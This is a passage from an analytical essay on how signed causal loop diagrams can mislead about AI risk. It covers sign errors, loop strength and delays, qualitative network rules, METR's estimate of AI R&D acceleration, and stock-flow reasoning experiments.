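If 5% of the arrows have the wrong sign, someone counting signs would misclassify about 17% of loops with four arrows and 33% of loops with ten.

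Richardson recommends taking each arrow separately and always asking what an increase at its tail would do. If the pace of releases increases, more flawed systems come into use, so the sign is a plus. The student should move on to the whole loop only after signing every arrow. This is good advice, but a student who considers only increases could sign every arrow correctly and never notice that some of them mean "adds to". In the epidemic, "same direction" looks false only when the infection rate falls.

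### How often people get signs wrong

There seems to be no published rate of sign errors for students, experts or journal articles. Schaffernicht writes that "most" of his students failed the two-graph test but gives no percentage, and he chose the task because it was deceptive.

Kastens and colleagues come closer to measuring it. They asked four geoscientists and 17 psychology undergraduates to read short passages from the popular media, draw the feedback loop in each and explain it in writing. But their score for the arrows combined whether each had a sign, whether the signs matched the person's own explanation, and whether there were enough links. A low score could come from any of these, and someone who made the same mistake in the drawing and the explanation would not lose marks for a mismatch.

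One of the geoscientists did get a loop wrong. The passage described how ageing people become weaker because they are less active, and less active because they are weaker, which is a reinforcing loop. The geoscientist drew a balancing loop instead, by adding a minus link from stress on bones and joints, which the passage never mentions. The written explanation called the loop "always negative, in that mobility always decreases", apparently taking "negative" to mean "bad". Richardson doubted that this confusion was a significant reason to avoid plus and minus signs, since a teacher could deal with it just by mentioning it. He may have been too optimistic, but one diagram out of eight is far too few to estimate how common the problem is.

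A later paper, *Cognitive Analysis of a Systems Thinking Educational Assignment* (Kastens and Shipley, 2025), reports that undergraduates add links that aren't in the text and draw some arrows backwards. Kastens and Shipley also suspect that minus links are harder to spot than plus links. In laboratory studies, people detected direct correlations more easily than inverse correlations of the same strength, but Kastens and Shipley know of no test of this with feedback loops.

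If mapmakers tend to overlook minus links, their maps of AI risk could make a runaway catastrophe look more likely than their own knowledge implies. A balancing loop needs an odd number of minus links, so a mapmaker who overlooks them will miss some of the ways in which a problem corrects itself.

Published diagrams are no easier to assess. *Strengthening a weak link* checked whether articles gave sources for their arrows, but not whether the signs were right. Signs are harder for others to check when an article gives no sources.

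*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) tested language models more directly, giving them passages with known answers and recording each mistake automatically. One passage described a balancing loop of eight made-up things, such as "auspongs" and "dominitoxings", so a model could not fall back on what it knew about the world. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date, added two links that weren't in the text. The test logs also record pluses where there should have been minuses, and the reverse. Giving the same passages to people would be an easy way to get the missing human error rate.

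A good score on such a test would only show that someone can copy signs correctly from a text. The harder problem is that, for many arrows in AI risk arguments, experts don't know the right sign, or more than one sign is right.

### Arrows with no single sign

In Sterman's example of price and revenue, the sign depends on how strongly buyers react. If a 1% price rise reduces sales by less than 1%, revenue goes up, and if it reduces them by more than 1%, revenue goes down. Both can happen within a single company. Suppose that it sells 200 units minus 10 for every dollar of the price:

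| Price | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 120 | $960 |
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $12 | 80 | $960 |

The arrow from price to revenue is a plus below $10 and a minus above $10. A manager who has only charged $8 and one who has only charged $12 would disagree about the sign, though each could be confident.

If the mapmaker draws separate pathways for earnings per sale and number of sales, as Sterman advises in The Systems Thinker, each sign is correct over the whole range. The diagram no longer shows whether revenue rises or falls, because that depends on the sizes of the two effects, but it shows the managers what they need to find out.

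The economic model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contains an arrow of this kind that matters for AI policy. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to build AGI, and safety, which reduces the risk that AGI leads to doom. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes towards speed and the risk rises, so the arrow from the number of firms to the risk has a plus sign.

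The arrow from each firm's resources to the risk has no single sign. It changes at a critical number of firms, the point beyond which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves. As a rough illustration, imagine that a firm values success at 100 and doom at −300:

- at a 20% risk of doom, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20;
- at a 30% risk, it is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20.

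More firms mean more risk, so a growing industry can pass from the first situation to the second. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that firms would go on racing even then because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

With fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on speed. With more firms, extra resources make it more dangerous. A limit on each firm's computing power would therefore have these effects in the model:

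| | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | Later | Later |
| Risk of doom once it arrives | Higher | Lower |

A map with a plain minus from "limits on computing power" to "risk of doom" would mislead policymakers in the left-hand column's situation. They couldn't tell which column applies just by counting AI companies, because the critical number depends on how much the firms value AGI and how likely and how bad they think doom would be. The model's firms may be more calculating than real ones, but the model is enough to show that the minus isn't obvious. Campaigners who want limits on computing power should therefore say which situation they think the world is in.

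Splitting the arrow, as Sterman recommends, may not be enough here. A mapmaker could draw one path from resources to speed and another from resources to safety, but the number of firms affects how each firm divides its resources between the two. The number of firms would therefore have to act on the arrows themselves, which a plus or minus sign can't express. The simplest solution is to write the condition next to the arrow ("plus if there are many firms, minus if there are few") or draw a separate map for each case.

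Sometimes an arrow has no single correct sign because the box it starts from combines things with opposite effects. According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that a government project that puts safety first could make the race safer, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious. Adding a developer can thus raise or lower the risk, depending on the kind of developer. Splitting "number of developers" into "private competitors" and "cautious public projects" would give each arrow a clear sign.

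Another model casts doubt on the first arrow in the earlier diagram, where competitive pressure shortens safety testing. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profits. They find that competition can make firms deploy AI too early if being first is valuable enough, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But competition can also make firms wait, because each would rather learn from its rivals' experiments than take the risk itself. A mapmaker who puts a minus sign on that arrow is assuming that the rewards for being first outweigh the benefits of learning from rivals, and should write that assumption on the map.

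## Why signed loops do not settle what will happen

Even a map with the right sign on every arrow can fit several futures, because a sign gives the direction of an influence but not its strength. Classifying a loop by multiplying its signs, with each plus as +1 and each minus as −1, also ignores strength. The regulation loop comes to (+1) × (+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1, which makes it balancing, and it would still be balancing if legislators barely reacted to incidents.

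Replacing the ones with actual strengths gives the loop's gain, which is the share of a change that comes back after one trip around the loop. Suppose that people spend 60 cents of every extra dollar they receive, and that whatever they spend becomes someone else's income. If the government spends an extra $100, the loop from income to spending and back returns $60, then $36, then $21.60, and so on. The total is

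$100 / (1 − 0.6) = $250

This loop is reinforcing, since each round of spending causes more spending, but the rounds shrink and the process stops by itself. With a gain of 1.1, the rounds would be $100, $110, $121 and so on without end. Richardson's *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity* (1984) gives economic multipliers like this one as an example of positive loops with a gain below one, and shows that the system as a whole then behaves like a balancing loop. A reader who takes a reinforcing loop on a map of AI risk to mean a runaway process is assuming a gain above one, which the map doesn't show.

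### One map with opposite futures

Most maps have several loops, so the outcome also depends on how strong the loops are compared with one another. The 2026 project on pausing AI built a miniature model to find out what it takes to stop a process that feeds on itself. "Capacity" in this model is the thing that grows, such as AI capability, and the "limiter" is whatever holds it back, such as regulation. The gap between the two drives both:

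- capacity → gap (+)
- gap → capacity (+)
- gap → limiter (+)
- limiter → gap (−)

The top two arrows form a reinforcing loop and the bottom two a balancing loop. The project reports that capacity grows exponentially if the gap turns into new capacity faster than it turns into new limits. If the two rates are equal, capacity grows in a straight line, and if the limiter's rate is higher, capacity levels off. One pair of equations that reproduces these results is

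dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

Here C is capacity, L is the limiter, and dC/dt and dL/dt are the speeds at which they change. The number *a* is the rate at which the gap turns into more capacity, and *k* is the rate at which it turns into more limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the gap itself changes:

d(C − L)/dt = (a − k)(C − L)

The gap after *t* years is therefore its starting size multiplied by e^((a−k)t). If *a* is larger than *k*, the gap grows faster and faster, and so does capacity, because its growth rate is proportional to the gap. If *k* is larger, the gap closes and capacity stops growing. The table shows what happens if capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0 and *a* is 0.5 per year.

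| *k* (per year) | Gap | Capacity after 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Widens | 23.4 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | Stays at 1 | 6 | Growth of 0.5 a year |
| 1 | Closes | 2 | Almost no further growth |

Each of the four signs is the same in every row, so someone who thinks regulation will catch up with AI and someone who thinks it never will could draw the same map. To find their disagreement, they would have to compare their estimates of *a* and *k*.

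When *k* is close to the dividing line, even a long record might not show whether capacity will level off. With *k* at 0.49, capacity grows forever, while with *k* at 0.51 it eventually levels off at 51. After ten years, however, capacity is 6.3 in the first case and 5.8 in the second, and any real measure of AI capability or regulation is probably too rough to tell these apart.

The model is too simple to use for forecasting. In it, governments respond to a gap of 20 exactly twenty times as strongly as to a gap of 1, and continue to do so for decades. But adding realistic detail would introduce more unknown numbers, so it would not make the signs more informative.

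### Loops that take turns

In the capacity-and-limiter model, *a* and *k* are fixed, so whichever loop is stronger at the start stays stronger. In many systems, the balance between loops changes over time. System dynamics researchers call a loop dominant while it has the most influence on how the system behaves, but they had often discussed shifts in dominance without defining them precisely. Under Richardson's definition for a system with one stock, the reinforcing loops dominate at a given moment if a slightly larger stock would grow faster, and the balancing loops dominate if it would grow more slowly.

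The earlier example of an epidemic in a town of 1,000 people has such a shift. Everyone who isn't sick can still catch the disease, so if I people are sick, the number of new infections in a week is

0.001 × I × (1,000 − I)

Calculus shows that one more sick person changes the number of new infections by about 1 − 0.002 × I, where I is the number of people already sick. When 100 people are sick, the change is +0.8, so an extra patient leads to more new infections and the reinforcing loop between sick people and infections dominates. When 815 are sick, the change is −0.63, because an extra patient also means one fewer person left to infect, and this effect is now the larger one. The balancing loop dominates once more than 500 people are sick, even though no arrow or sign has changed.

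New infections in the town rise every week until the balancing loop takes over. An observer with a correctly signed map would know that the loop existed, but not when it would take over. The timing depends on the size of the town, which isn't on the map. Progress in AI could slow similarly if, for example, developers ran short of electricity, and a map of signs would look the same whether the shortage was one year away or twenty.

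Delays also change what a loop does. Suppose the limiter in the earlier model takes four years to start working, perhaps because legislators need that long to agree. Capacity meanwhile grows unchecked from 1 to 7.4. If *k* is then 1, capacity still levels off, but at 14.8 instead of 2. The pausing-AI project similarly concludes that a modest transparency law may be worth more than it seems if it helps governments react sooner.

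A long enough delay can make a balancing loop destabilise the thing it is meant to control. Suppose there have been 140 AI incidents a year for some time and regulators want 100. Each year they tighten or relax the rules by enough to remove 60% of the gap. If their figures are up to date, incidents fall to 116, then 106, then 103. If their figures are three years old, they keep tightening long after incidents have fallen below 100, and the number drops to 34 in the fifth year. They then relax the rules for too long, and incidents reach 198 in the twelfth year, more than at the start. The swings keep growing. The loop is balancing in both cases, and the delay mark on the map doesn't show which case applies.

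### Routes with opposite signs

A causal map can be ambiguous even without loops. More capable AI can speed up research on how to control AI, which makes a loss of control less likely, but it also makes any badly behaved system more powerful, which has the opposite effect. The map then has one negative and one positive route from "AI capability" to "loss of control", so its signs can't show whether more capability raises or lowers the risk overall.

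In *Fundamental Concepts of Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (1990), the computer scientist Michael Wellman worked out what can be inferred from signs alone. His networks are acyclic, like Bayesian belief networks, but use signs instead of probability tables. A plus from A to B means that a higher A makes higher values of B more likely, whatever the state of the other boxes that point to B. Arrows whose sign depends on circumstances, such as the one from AI firms' resources to the risk of doom, get a question mark.

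Wellman's rules for combining signs are simple. Along a single route the signs multiply, as they do around a loop. Where several routes join the same two boxes, the signs add:

- plus and plus make plus;
- minus and minus make minus;
- plus and minus make "?".

A question mark added to any other sign, or multiplied by a plus or minus, is still a question mark, so ambiguity spreads. If the effect of AI capability on loss of control is "?" in the example, and the map has an arrow from loss of control to "public support for a ban", then the effect of capability on support by that route is "?" too.

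The question marks are useful because they show where a mapmaker needs numbers, and rough estimates may be enough. Anyone confident that the harmful route is stronger than the helpful one can replace "?" with a plus without knowing the size of either effect.

Wellman's networks exclude loops. *The Qualitative Analysis of Partially Specified Systems* (1974), by the ecologist Richard Levins, had already described a way to include them. His method, loop analysis, applies to a system in a steady state. It is used to work out where each quantity would settle after a permanent push on one of them. The answer depends on the routes from the push to that quantity and on the feedback among the boxes each route bypasses.

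Following the signs of the arrows on a causal map can give the wrong answer. Suppose that algae in a lake feed tiny grazing animals, which in turn feed fish, and that fertiliser makes the algae grow faster. Adding fertiliser can leave the lake with more algae and more fish but the same number of grazers, even though the arrows from fertiliser to algae and from algae to grazers are both positive. This happens if the births and deaths of the fish depend only on how many grazers there are to eat. The fish population can then hold steady at only one number of grazers. If there are more grazers than that, the fish multiply until they have eaten the surplus.

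Regulation could work like the fish. Suppose legislators keep tightening the rules whenever there are more than ten serious incidents a year, and relax them whenever there are fewer. A boom in AI investment will then increase incidents for a time, but the number will return to ten, under stricter rules, unless delays cause swings like those above. A reader who followed the plus signs from investment to releases to incidents would wrongly expect a lasting increase.

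Loop analysis probably works less well for AI than for lakes, because AI development isn't close to a steady state. The capacity-and-limiter model, for instance, has no steady state to return to when *a* is larger than *k*.

The number of routes grows quickly with the size of a map. In the densest acyclic map, the boxes are in order and each has an arrow to every later one. The table shows how often the first box would have a clear effect on the last if each arrow were equally likely to be positive or negative.

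| Boxes | Routes from first to last | Chance that all routes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 16 | 0.1% |

Allowing loops makes the outcome harder to predict. If every box can affect every other box and itself, the answer to one of Levins's questions is a sum of 2 terms for three boxes, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten. The sum's sign is certain only if all the terms have the same sign.

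Real maps have far fewer arrows than this, and their signs are not random, so many of their effects will be clear. But a map may also look clear because someone left out the weaker arrows to make it readable, as Cottier did to stay within his "clutter budget". Removing a weak negative route turns a "?" into a plus. That is fine if the route is weak, but deciding whether it is again requires a judgement about strength.

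### Searching a map for the best place to intervene

Some researchers have tried to learn more from large causal loop diagrams without estimating the strength of any link. They treat the diagram as a network and calculate which boxes are most central, hoping that these are leverage points, where a small change would have a large effect. *Quantifying a Systems Map* applied this method to a diagram of the causes of childhood obesity.

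One common measure, betweenness centrality, reflects how often a box lies on the shortest route between two others. Another, closeness centrality, reflects how short the routes are between a box and the rest. According to *Mapping the multicausality of Alzheimer's disease through group model building*, both assume that the shortest routes tend to be the strongest, because something can interfere at each intermediate step.

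Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, found 29 papers that use network analysis to search for leverage points, 22 of them published since 2021. Some base policy advice on the results. To test the approach, Crielaard and colleagues drew five versions of one diagram about body weight and social norms. The versions differed only in choices a modeller might reasonably make, such as whether to show intermediate steps or to merge eating and exercise into one box. One version only removed the box for the difference between people's body mass index (BMI) and their ideal BMI, and linked its neighbours directly. Written as equations, this version would produce exactly the same simulation as the original.

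The five diagrams represented the same system, so their rankings should have been much the same. But three of the four measures the team tried gave inconsistent rankings. In the original diagram, the group's norm about weight ranked as more important than individual BMI, which would favour a community campaign. Adding intermediate steps reversed the order, which would favour helping individuals change their diets. The fourth measure, a form of closeness that follows the direction of the arrows, was mostly consistent, though Crielaard and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence.

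They also argue that even if the measures were consistent, they would be unsuitable, because some ignore the direction of the arrows and none accounts for the signs. A high score therefore can't show whether to increase or reduce a factor, or whether changing it would help with one problem while making another worse. The scores also rate each factor alone, although two interventions may reinforce each other or cancel out.

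The six-link diagram of AI competition shows that centrality scores can mean little. Its most central box by betweenness is "flawed systems in use", which lies on the shortest route between nine pairs of other boxes, followed by "incidents" with seven. But regulators already want to fix flawed systems, so it doesn't help them to learn that these systems are important. The scores would also be the same if the arrow from incidents to regulation were negative, meaning that every accident led governments to loosen the rules.

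Crielaard and colleagues think that adding weights to the arrows, including negative ones, would be an improvement. Even then, network analysis could not handle an influence that works only under some condition. In their example, fewer cars lead to more cycling only if the streets are suitable for bicycles. For AI risk, the hard part would be obtaining the weights.

### What it takes to measure one loop

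The loop for which someone has probably tried hardest to measure the strength is the one in which AI helps to build better AI:

- AI capability → speed of AI research (+)
- speed of AI research → AI capability (+)

Few people who follow AI would dispute either sign. They disagree about how far the loop can go, because improvements may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose that each major improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast, and that the first took 12 months. If each one takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before, the next two will take 10.4 months and 9 months, and progress will speed up. If each takes 1.7 times as much work, they will take 13.6 months and 15.4 months, and progress will slow down, even though the signs on the map are the same in both cases.

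Hardly any other arrow in an AI risk argument has had as much attention as the one examined in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studies a single company. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a METR passage that lists data on each stage of training, the computing power used, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one.

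METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. For its main measure, METR combines many test results into one score, and it estimates that this score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and that it is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Over three years, the low estimate would bring as much progress as 3.3 years at the old pace, and the high estimate as much as 8.7 years.

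The estimate is still much better than a guess. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The scores of unreleased models also made it much harder to argue that there had been a single jump, with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. Someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue this.

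A faster pace doesn't by itself show that the loop is compounding. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a much better research tool would also produce a faster but steady pace. In a compounding loop, each improvement speeds up the next, so the pace keeps rising. METR did not see clear evidence of compounding in its main measure, but said that other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, made it more plausible. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

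It is also hard to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR estimates about 80% but calls that figure substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, which a company can increase separately.

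Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for this would bring AI's share below 50%. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where "∝" means "is proportional to" and labour includes work done by AI. By this formula, progress could double because AI multiplied research labour by 3.5 while compute for experiments stayed the same. It could also double because labour and compute each doubled. An outsider who saw only the faster progress couldn't tell which had happened, although AI's effect on labour is much larger in the first case.

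Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much stronger effect on labour from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that AI progress comes from both better software and training compute, so software must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally to software, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because the extra progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with her estimate, but Cotra considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

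The disagreement matters for policy. If Tadepalli is right that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them, then part of the loop runs through those purchases:

AI capability → speed of researchers → R&D compute → AI capability

Every arrow on this route is positive, so adding it to the map doesn't change any signs. But the route gives governments a place to intervene, and Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules that restrict compute for research. How much such rules would slow AI progress depends on how much of the loop's strength comes from this route, and METR's published figures don't show that.

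## How people misjudge quantities that build up

A reader who knows the strength of every arrow in a causal map can still draw the wrong conclusion if one of its boxes is a stock, a quantity that keeps rising as long as its inflow is larger than its outflow. Many highly educated people misjudge how stocks change, a mistake researchers call stock-flow failure.

### Bathtubs and department stores

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, gave students at MIT's business school a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub, and asked them to draw how the amount in the tub changed. In the easier version, the tub starts with 100 litres and loses 50 litres a second, while the inflow switches every four seconds between 75 and 25 litres a second. The amount rises to 200 litres and falls back to 100 in straight lines, then repeats. In the harder version, the inflow zigzags,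 so the amount follows a series of curves.

Neither version needs more than school arithmetic. Cronin and Gonzalez (2007), in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, report that only 36% of the students answered correctly. That figure is probably for the harder version, because Sterman (2009), in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, reports that MIT students averaged 83% on the simplest one. Most of them could apparently handle constant flows but struggled when a flow changed.

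Sterman later devised a task that doesn't involve drawing. A graph shows how many people enter and leave a department store in each minute of half an hour, and participants answer four questions:

1. When did the most people enter?
2. When did the most people leave?
3. When were the most people in the store?
4. When were the fewest people in the store?

More people enter the store than leave until minute 13, then more leave than enter. The store is therefore fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross. It is emptiest at the end, because it loses twice as many people after minute 13 as it gained before. According to Cronin and Gonzalez, 94% of MIT graduate students correctly answered the two questions about flows, but only 42% did so for the two about the stock.

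Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave the task to 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus. About 95% could tell when the most people entered and left, but only 44% could tell when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answer for when it was fullest was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin, but the store kept filling for another five minutes.

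The team then tested several excuses for the students. Perhaps they had trouble with line graphs, so 271 others received a simpler, 12-minute problem in one of four formats:

| Format | Found fullest minute | Found emptiest minute |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 69% | 55% |
| Table | 54% | 45% |
| Text | 47% | 42% |

People did best with the bar graph, but its advantage over the line graph could be due to chance. A more familiar setting did not clearly help either. When 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University answered questions about a store, a bathtub or the distance between two cars, only 28% overall could say when the stock was largest. Each of the three groups had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

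Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the errors. At George Mason University, Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates that they could leave an hour-long session as soon as all their answers were right, and marked the wrong ones so they could try again. On the first attempt, 16% found the fullest minute, compared with 19% of students who had no such incentive. By the sixth attempt, 81% had found it, but the rest were still wrong when the hour ran out. Some of the later successes may have been lucky guesses, since a student could try each prominent point on the graph in turn.

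Another group of 37 students was given an even simpler exercise. Ten people enter an empty store each minute and five leave, and the students had to write down how many were in the store each minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

### Why people expect the stock to look like the flow

Cronin and colleagues think many people use a shortcut called the correlation heuristic. People who use it expect a stock to follow the same pattern over time as its inflow or its net flow (inflow minus outflow). If the flow rises and then falls, they expect the stock to rise and fall with it.

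To test this, the team showed each of 282 MIT students one of eight pairs of inflows and outflows and asked them to draw the number of people in the store. 83% drew the right shape when both flows were constant, but 19% did when the outflow was constant and the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Across all eight pairs, 71% of the wrong drawings had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

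The shortcut sometimes works, which may be why people trust it. Cronin and colleagues point out that the US budget deficit and national debt both rose sharply between 1950 and 2005. But any deficit adds to the debt, even if it is smaller than the previous year's, and only a surplus reduces the debt.

A flow and its stock rise together most reliably when the flow grows exponentially. If developers release 100 flawed AI systems one year, then 200, 400 and 800, and retire none, the total goes from 100 to 300, 700 and 1,500, so it also roughly doubles each year. Someone who saw only those years could reasonably conclude that releases and the total move together. They would then wrongly expect the total to fall once releases began to fall, which is also when they might be asking whether a new policy was working.

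Cronin and Gonzalez doubt that people are only matching shapes. The wrong answers suggest to them that people do subtract the outflow from the inflow, but forget what was there already. In effect, they use the first of these equations instead of the second:

stock = inflow − outflow

new stock = old stock + inflow − outflow

This would explain why so many students chose minute 8 in the store task, and why others wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

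### The flawed-systems example

Suppose 500 flawed AI systems are in use. Developers add 100 in the first month and 10 fewer each month after that, and retire 40 every month.

| Month | Added | Retired | In use at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 560 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 610 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 650 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 680 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 700 |
| 6 | 50 | 40 | 710 |
| 7 | 40 | 40 | 710 |
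| 8 | 30 | 40 | 700 |

The number of systems added each month halves by month 6, yet the total rises from 500 to 710. The total starts to fall only in month 8, when developers add fewer systems than they retire. If the trend continues, they add none after month 10, but the total doesn't drop below 500 until month 14.

Someone who expected the total to rise and fall with the additions would think it had been falling since month 2. Someone who subtracted the retirements but forgot the systems already in use would get 60, 50, 40 and so on, and conclude that the problem was at its worst in month 1. Either person might tell a legislator in month 6 that the danger was decreasing, even though more flawed systems would be in use than ever before.

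A causal map would probably show this as "flawed releases → flawed systems in use (+)". If the map's key defines the plus as "moves in the same direction", the definition Richardson criticised for flows into stocks, then readers who follow the key will be using the correlation heuristic. The arrow also doesn't show that 500 systems were there at the start.

Adding an arrow with a minus sign for retirements might not help much. People usually read a causal map by following a change from box to box. Retirements stay at 40 a month in this example, so a reader has no reason to look at them, even though they determine whether the total rises or falls.

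Cronin and colleagues tested eight pairs of flows, one of which has the same shape as months 1 to 7, with the inflow falling steadily until it meets a constant outflow. Of the 35 students who saw that pair, 44% drew the stock wrongly. Nearly half of the students who were wrong drew a straight line going up, so they knew that the stock was rising and missed only that the rise was slowing down. Another third of them, or about one in seven of all 35 students, drew a straight line going down.

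One in seven is the more relevant figure for someone who only wants to know whether the problem is growing, and it's much less alarming than 44%. But the participants were MIT graduate students, most with technical or economic training, and their graph showed the inflow above the outflow throughout. A causal map has neither line, and nobody seems to have measured how often people reading one make the same mistake.

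### Whether the graphs and questions are to blame

Psychologists have suggested that the tasks themselves may cause some of the errors. Cronin and Gonzalez came to suspect that the graph was partly responsible after ruling out other explanations. In their first experiment, 81 students did no better when the graph showed money in a bank account, or when they believed that researchers would use their answers to compare their university with others. In the second, students answered questions about the stock correctly 37% of the time when the graph had just two straight lines with five points on each, although they could have worked out the answers by adding and subtracting small numbers.

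The graph's design did affect which wrong answer people gave. In a class of 36 students who saw the original store graph, 30 misidentified the minute when the store was fullest, and 25 of those picked the point where the gap between the lines was widest. When the lines were parallel, so there was no such point, 56% of answers about the stock were "cannot be determined", compared with about 11% for the original graph. Cronin and Gonzalez concluded that people looking at these graphs notice the flows and overlook the stock. That may well be true, but removing the misleading points didn't help more people answer correctly.

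People who saw text or tables instead of a graph did just as badly, which is also evidence against blaming the graph. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, tested the idea more thoroughly with 957 people recruited online. They drew 18 versions of the store graph, changing where the lines crossed and how much larger one of the areas between them was. Participants identified the larger area about 98% of the time, and that was all they needed to know to work out when the store was emptiest. Yet only 13% gave the right minute for when it was emptiest, and 18% for when it was fullest. None of the changes to the graph made a detectable difference.

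The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation for the errors. In *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, Jensen (2005) broke the bathtub problem into parts for first-year engineering students, and many students misunderstood some of the questions. Gonzalez and colleagues mention an experiment by Fischer and Gonzalez in which people made fewer errors when the questions drew attention to the overall trend instead of a single minute, but they leave open how much of the difficulty comes from the format of the questions.

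Misreading the question might explain some of the answers of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A student could take "how many people are in the store each minute" to mean how many more there are than a minute earlier. But the next problem asked its question more clearly, and none of the 18 students who failed this exercise found the minute when the store was fullest, while about half of the other 19 did.

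The percentages depend on the question and on who is answering it, so neither 42% nor any other figure from these experiments is a reliable estimate of the share of policymakers who would read a map of AI risk correctly.

### Analogies, debts and lessons

Comparing two similar problems can help people, though perhaps not for long. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, asked 63 people to compare a problem about a bank account with one about a water tank before they tried the store task. For some of them, the stock in both problems rose and then fell, as it does in the store. These people did better than those whose practice problems behaved differently:

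| Practice problems | Found fullest minute | Found emptiest minute |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved like the store | 66% | 72% |
| Behaved differently | 42% | 39% |

The gain appeared only when the practice graphs also looked like the store graph. In that condition they were essentially the same graph with a different story, so some people may have recognised the picture without understanding it. In a second experiment, with 83 people, practice on problems that behaved like the store brought no significant gain overall. It did seem to help among the 25 people who had drawn the stock wrongly during practice. Of the 12 whose practice problems behaved like the store, 8 then identified the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 3 of the 13 whose problems behaved differently.

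Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*, gave students the reverse problem. They showed them a graph of atmospheric carbon dioxide rising and then levelling off, and asked what path of emissions would produce it. Emissions have to fall until they match the amount nature absorbs, but far more students drew them rising than falling. When the problem was about debt, or came with a comparison to debt, neither answer clearly outnumbered the other.

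The students may simply have thought that debt is bad and that people should spend less. In *Valence Matters in Judgments of Stock Accumulation in Blood Glucose Control*, Gonzalez, Sanchez-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people did better with growing debt than with growing savings, although the two problems were mathematically the same. A reader of an AI risk map could likewise support fewer flawed releases just because flaws are bad. They would be right to want fewer, but they couldn't work out from that alone that the total shrinks only when releases fall below 40 a month.

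Teaching seems to work better. Sterman found that a half-term course at MIT reduced errors, though a minority of students still expected the stock to look like the flow. The evidence for short lessons is weaker. He reports that after a 90-minute class elsewhere, the average score on the simplest bathtub task rose from 36% to 54%, but the students had already seen nearly identical questions, and 30 of the original 94 didn't take the second test.

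### Whether a diagram helps

Few researchers have tested how well people can predict what will happen from a system dynamics diagram, and Veldhuis and Korzilius, in *Seeing with the mind*, knew of no earlier research on this. In their experiment, 39 young adults watched a four-minute presentation about stocks, flows and feedback, and then received two problems, each with a stock-and-flow diagram. Another 49 received the problems as text only. Both groups had to work out how the stock would behave over time.

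| Problem | Lesson and diagram | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | 41% correct | 41% correct |
| Epidemic | 33% correct | 27% correct |

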